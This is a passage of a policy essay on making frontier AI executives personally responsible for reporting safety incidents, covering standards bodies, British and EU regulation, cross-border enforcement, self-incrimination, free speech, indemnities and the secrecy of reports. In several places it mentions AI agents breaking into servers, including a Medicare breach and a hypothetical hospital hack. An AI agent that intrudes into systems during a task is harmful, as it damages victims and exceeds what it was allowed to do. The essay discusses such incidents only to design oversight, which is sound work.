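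The European Commission has the clearest equivalent for AI. Through its AI Office, it can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer that refuses. It could threaten withdrawal to get information from a company. But the AI Act gives it no power to approve or remove executives, so the EU would have to amend the Act before the Commission could enforce a personal duty.

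The American government improvised a similar power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Officials who can take away a company's main product could presumably also press it to replace an executive, without published criteria, a hearing or an appeal. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead, which could at least give an executive these protections.

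#### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published in July 2026 while he was still running DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of brokers. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

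FINRA registers the people who sell securities, but Hassabis's body would test models. "Vetting key personnel" appears only in a list of practices the body would encourage developers to adopt. The developer would apparently do the vetting, and the phrase comes right after internal cybersecurity, so Hassabis was probably thinking more of spies and saboteurs than of executives who mislead regulators.

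A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for a similar body that, like FINRA, would report to the SEC. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) says it was still unclear how the body would assess models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The article mentions no plan to approve or discipline executives.

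The SEC would be an odd choice to oversee an AI self-regulatory body, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies at the time. Fortune (2026) explained the choice by reporting, apparently wrongly, that no other federal agency has explicit authority to oversee a self-regulatory body. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for futures brokers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees another for the reliability of the electricity grid. Congress could put an AI body under whichever agency understood the technology best.

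American courts would also limit what such a body could do to a person. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably can't hold that power by itself. The same year, the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC needs a jury trial to fine someone for securities fraud. An AI body might therefore need a government agency's approval before banning an executive, and might have to go to court to fine one.

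FINRA has powerful critics, and a House bill from Representative Lisa McClain would transfer its main powers to the SEC. However, The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* notes that the SEC lost hundreds of employees last year and may not have the capacity to take on this work.

#### What the developers want

Developers are already planning a standards body without waiting for the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described it as another body on the FINRA model. Such a body could write a personal duty into its membership contract and require members not to employ anyone it had barred. But brokers obey FINRA because the law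 requires them to join, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body to keep a barred executive.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a model's release from its first day, while Altman has suggested an international body like the one for nuclear energy. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five elements for a federal law, none of which is a duty on executives: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and wider control over the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also reports that the government could block unsafe models under his plan.

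The AI versions that Hassabis and Amodei propose include tests but leave out named individuals. This is a curious omission, because the regulators they want to copy, FINRA and the FAA, both regulate people. FINRA keeps a file on every registered broker. The FAA licenses pilots, and American airlines must fill certain posts, including director of safety, with qualified people.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi doubts that a law can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. A personal duty would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, because it would apply to what the manager knew, regardless of which document it appeared in.

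#### Calls for a British AI law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges Andy Burnham's government to keep that promise by creating a frontier AI regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with developers, but it can't compel them to cooperate or act on what it finds. Ritchie wants compulsory tests before release but doesn't discuss approving executives.

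His advice on organising the regulator is still useful for a personal duty. Developers might tell AISI less if they thought it would pass everything to a body that could punish them, so he recommends keeping the two separate and limiting what they share. An executive could then discuss a puzzling test result with AISI before deciding whether it was reportable. The law would have to make clear that this conversation didn't count as a report. Otherwise, a manager could mention a serious danger to AISI and claim to have told the government.

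Burnham planned to present ideas on AI regulation at the G20 meeting in December 2026, according to The National. King Charles launched a separate set of principles that month with support from Hassabis and others. The principles call for developers and the businesses that use AI to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their sponsors did not design them as a basis for regulation.

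The Online Safety Act already lets the British regulator Ofcom ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the rules, even if its owner has no office in Britain. A frontier AI regulator with the same power could ask a court to block the services of a developer that refused to name its managers or kept a barred manager in post.

### Executives in another country

Blocking a company's whole service to punish one executive is drastic, but foreign governments have few milder options if the executive is in San Francisco. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and failing to tell an Australian regulator about a safety risk would probably not be a crime in the United States.

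A government could instead require each developer to appoint a local manager who would be personally liable, but this person might know too little. When Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's Australian team about the Medicare breach on 16 September, it had to arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for the following week. A local manager who depended on the same colleagues could be the last to hear about an incident. The law would therefore have to give the local manager a right to see incident reports, and treat a refusal by head office as a breach by the company.

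Britain has an advantage because DeepMind is based in London and some of the people who run a frontier developer live within reach of British courts. Smaller countries could act together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could jointly make access to their markets conditional on tests and audits. These countries could also agree to recognise one another's bans, so that an executive barred by Japan could not run the company's business in Brazil.

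Cooperation between regulators would also reduce paperwork. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. If each of their governments had its own form and deadline, a manager could break the law in several countries while trying to comply in others. One notice to a lead regulator, which would pass it on to the others, would be much easier to get right.

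### The right not to incriminate oneself

A personal duty to report can require people to provide evidence against themselves. If a head of research approved a reckless test and an AI agent then hacked a hospital, their report might help a prosecutor build a case against them. The US Constitution protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves, so placing the duty on the company alone avoids most of this problem.

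The Supreme Court has allowed some personal duties to report. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and leave their name and address. The law applied to all drivers, and most accidents are not crimes. But in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the court had protected a man who failed to register as a gambler, because registering would have helped prosecutors in the many states where gambling was illegal.

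A duty to report AI incidents is more like the reporting duty on drivers than the one on gamblers, at least while most incidents break no criminal law. It would become more like the duty on gamblers if Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill and made many break-ins by AI agents a crime. A law could reduce the risk of self-incrimination by requiring the company to send the report and making the manager responsible only for ensuring that it does. The Supreme Court has held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee.

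Limits on how the government can use a report would help too. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had treated Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, unfairly because prosecutors had read to the jury answers that inspectors had compelled him to give. British law now generally keeps answers compelled by financial investigators out of criminal trials of the person who gave them. That protection covers answers to an investigator's demands, so an AI law would have to extend it to unrequested reports. The protection should not cover false reports, or executives could lie without risk.

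### Free speech and Fuenmayor's challenge

The American right to free speech includes a right not to speak, which AI companies could use to resist a reporting duty. The most worrying precedent for regulators is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and similar content. A federal appeals court found the law probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on controversial subjects.

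Courts have been much more tolerant of laws that require businesses to give plain facts about their products, so the outcome of a case could depend on how the duty is worded. "An agent ran commands on a government server on 18 June" is a fact, but whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly an opinion, which a company could object to having to express. The first notice should report what happened, and the regulator should decide how dangerous it was. This would be easier for the items on a list than for an open standard like SC4, which requires a manager to judge what is important.

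British courts may soon consider a related argument. Coyle (2026) reports in *BancTrust chief says will challenge UK fine for disclosure failures* that Fuenmayor, the BancTrust chief executive, plans to challenge his fine on the grounds that it would breach his freedom of speech and human rights. He blames the freezing of his accounts on a human rights event that his bank sponsored, so he can at least argue that politics and disclosure overlap in his case.

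The argument looks hard to win. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, lets governments restrict speech if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for a legitimate purpose. The FCA did not punish Fuenmayor for sponsoring the event or criticising Venezuela. Telling a regulator in confidence about frozen accounts is a small burden on someone who chose to run a bank.

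An AI executive might have a stronger argument under another part of the same test, which requires that people be able to foresee, with advice if necessary, what a law requires of them. Bankers have plenty of guidance, but the first AI executive to face a fine under an open standard might have had nothing to consult. A regulator could answer much of this objection by publishing worked examples before punishing anyone and issuing only warnings in the first year.

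### Lawyers, insurers and secrecy

As in finance, a manager could withhold lawyers' privileged notes on an incident but would have to report the facts. It is more awkward when a company wants to show the regulator its lawyers' findings, because in the United States a company that gives a privileged document to one agency usually loses the privilege against everybody else, including people suing it. Congress made an exception for banks, which can share such documents with their supervisors without losing the privilege against others. A similar exception for AI developers would do the public little harm and would remove one reason to delay.

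Indemnities could do more damage to the scheme, because executives don't bear a fine that the company pays. The FCA doesn't let firms pay its fines for their staff or insure against them. But in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company can cover an officer's fine if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests. An executive who kept quiet to protect a product launch might well argue that they met this test.

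An AI law would need its own ban on paying or insuring these fines. A company could still reimburse an executive through a larger bonus the next year, so the regulator would need the power to inspect the pay of anyone it had fined. The ban should not cover legal costs unless the executive is found to have hidden the danger deliberately. If executives had to pay their own legal costs, only people who could afford years of litigation would accept the posts, and a manager with a good defence might settle because the lawyers would cost more than the fine. Insurance cannot relieve an executive of a disqualification, which is another reason to rely more on disqualification than on fines.

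Keeping the reports secret would be a problem even if everybody cooperated. A report that explains how an agent broke into a server is also a set of instructions for breaking into it, and a regulator that collected hundreds of such reports would attract spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where America's cybersecurity agency kept security assessments from chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they took any data. The first notice should therefore leave out the technical details. Inspectors could read those on the developer's premises, if the developer were required to preserve them.

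The law would also have to set when the public is told. During the Medicare incident, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The company had just promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, and nobody in Canberra knew whether that covered Medicare. A statute could require the company and regulator to wait until the victim had repaired the fault, and then to publish a summary within, say, 90 days of the first notice. Without a deadline, a regulator that had ignored a serious report could hide its own mistake as well as the company's.
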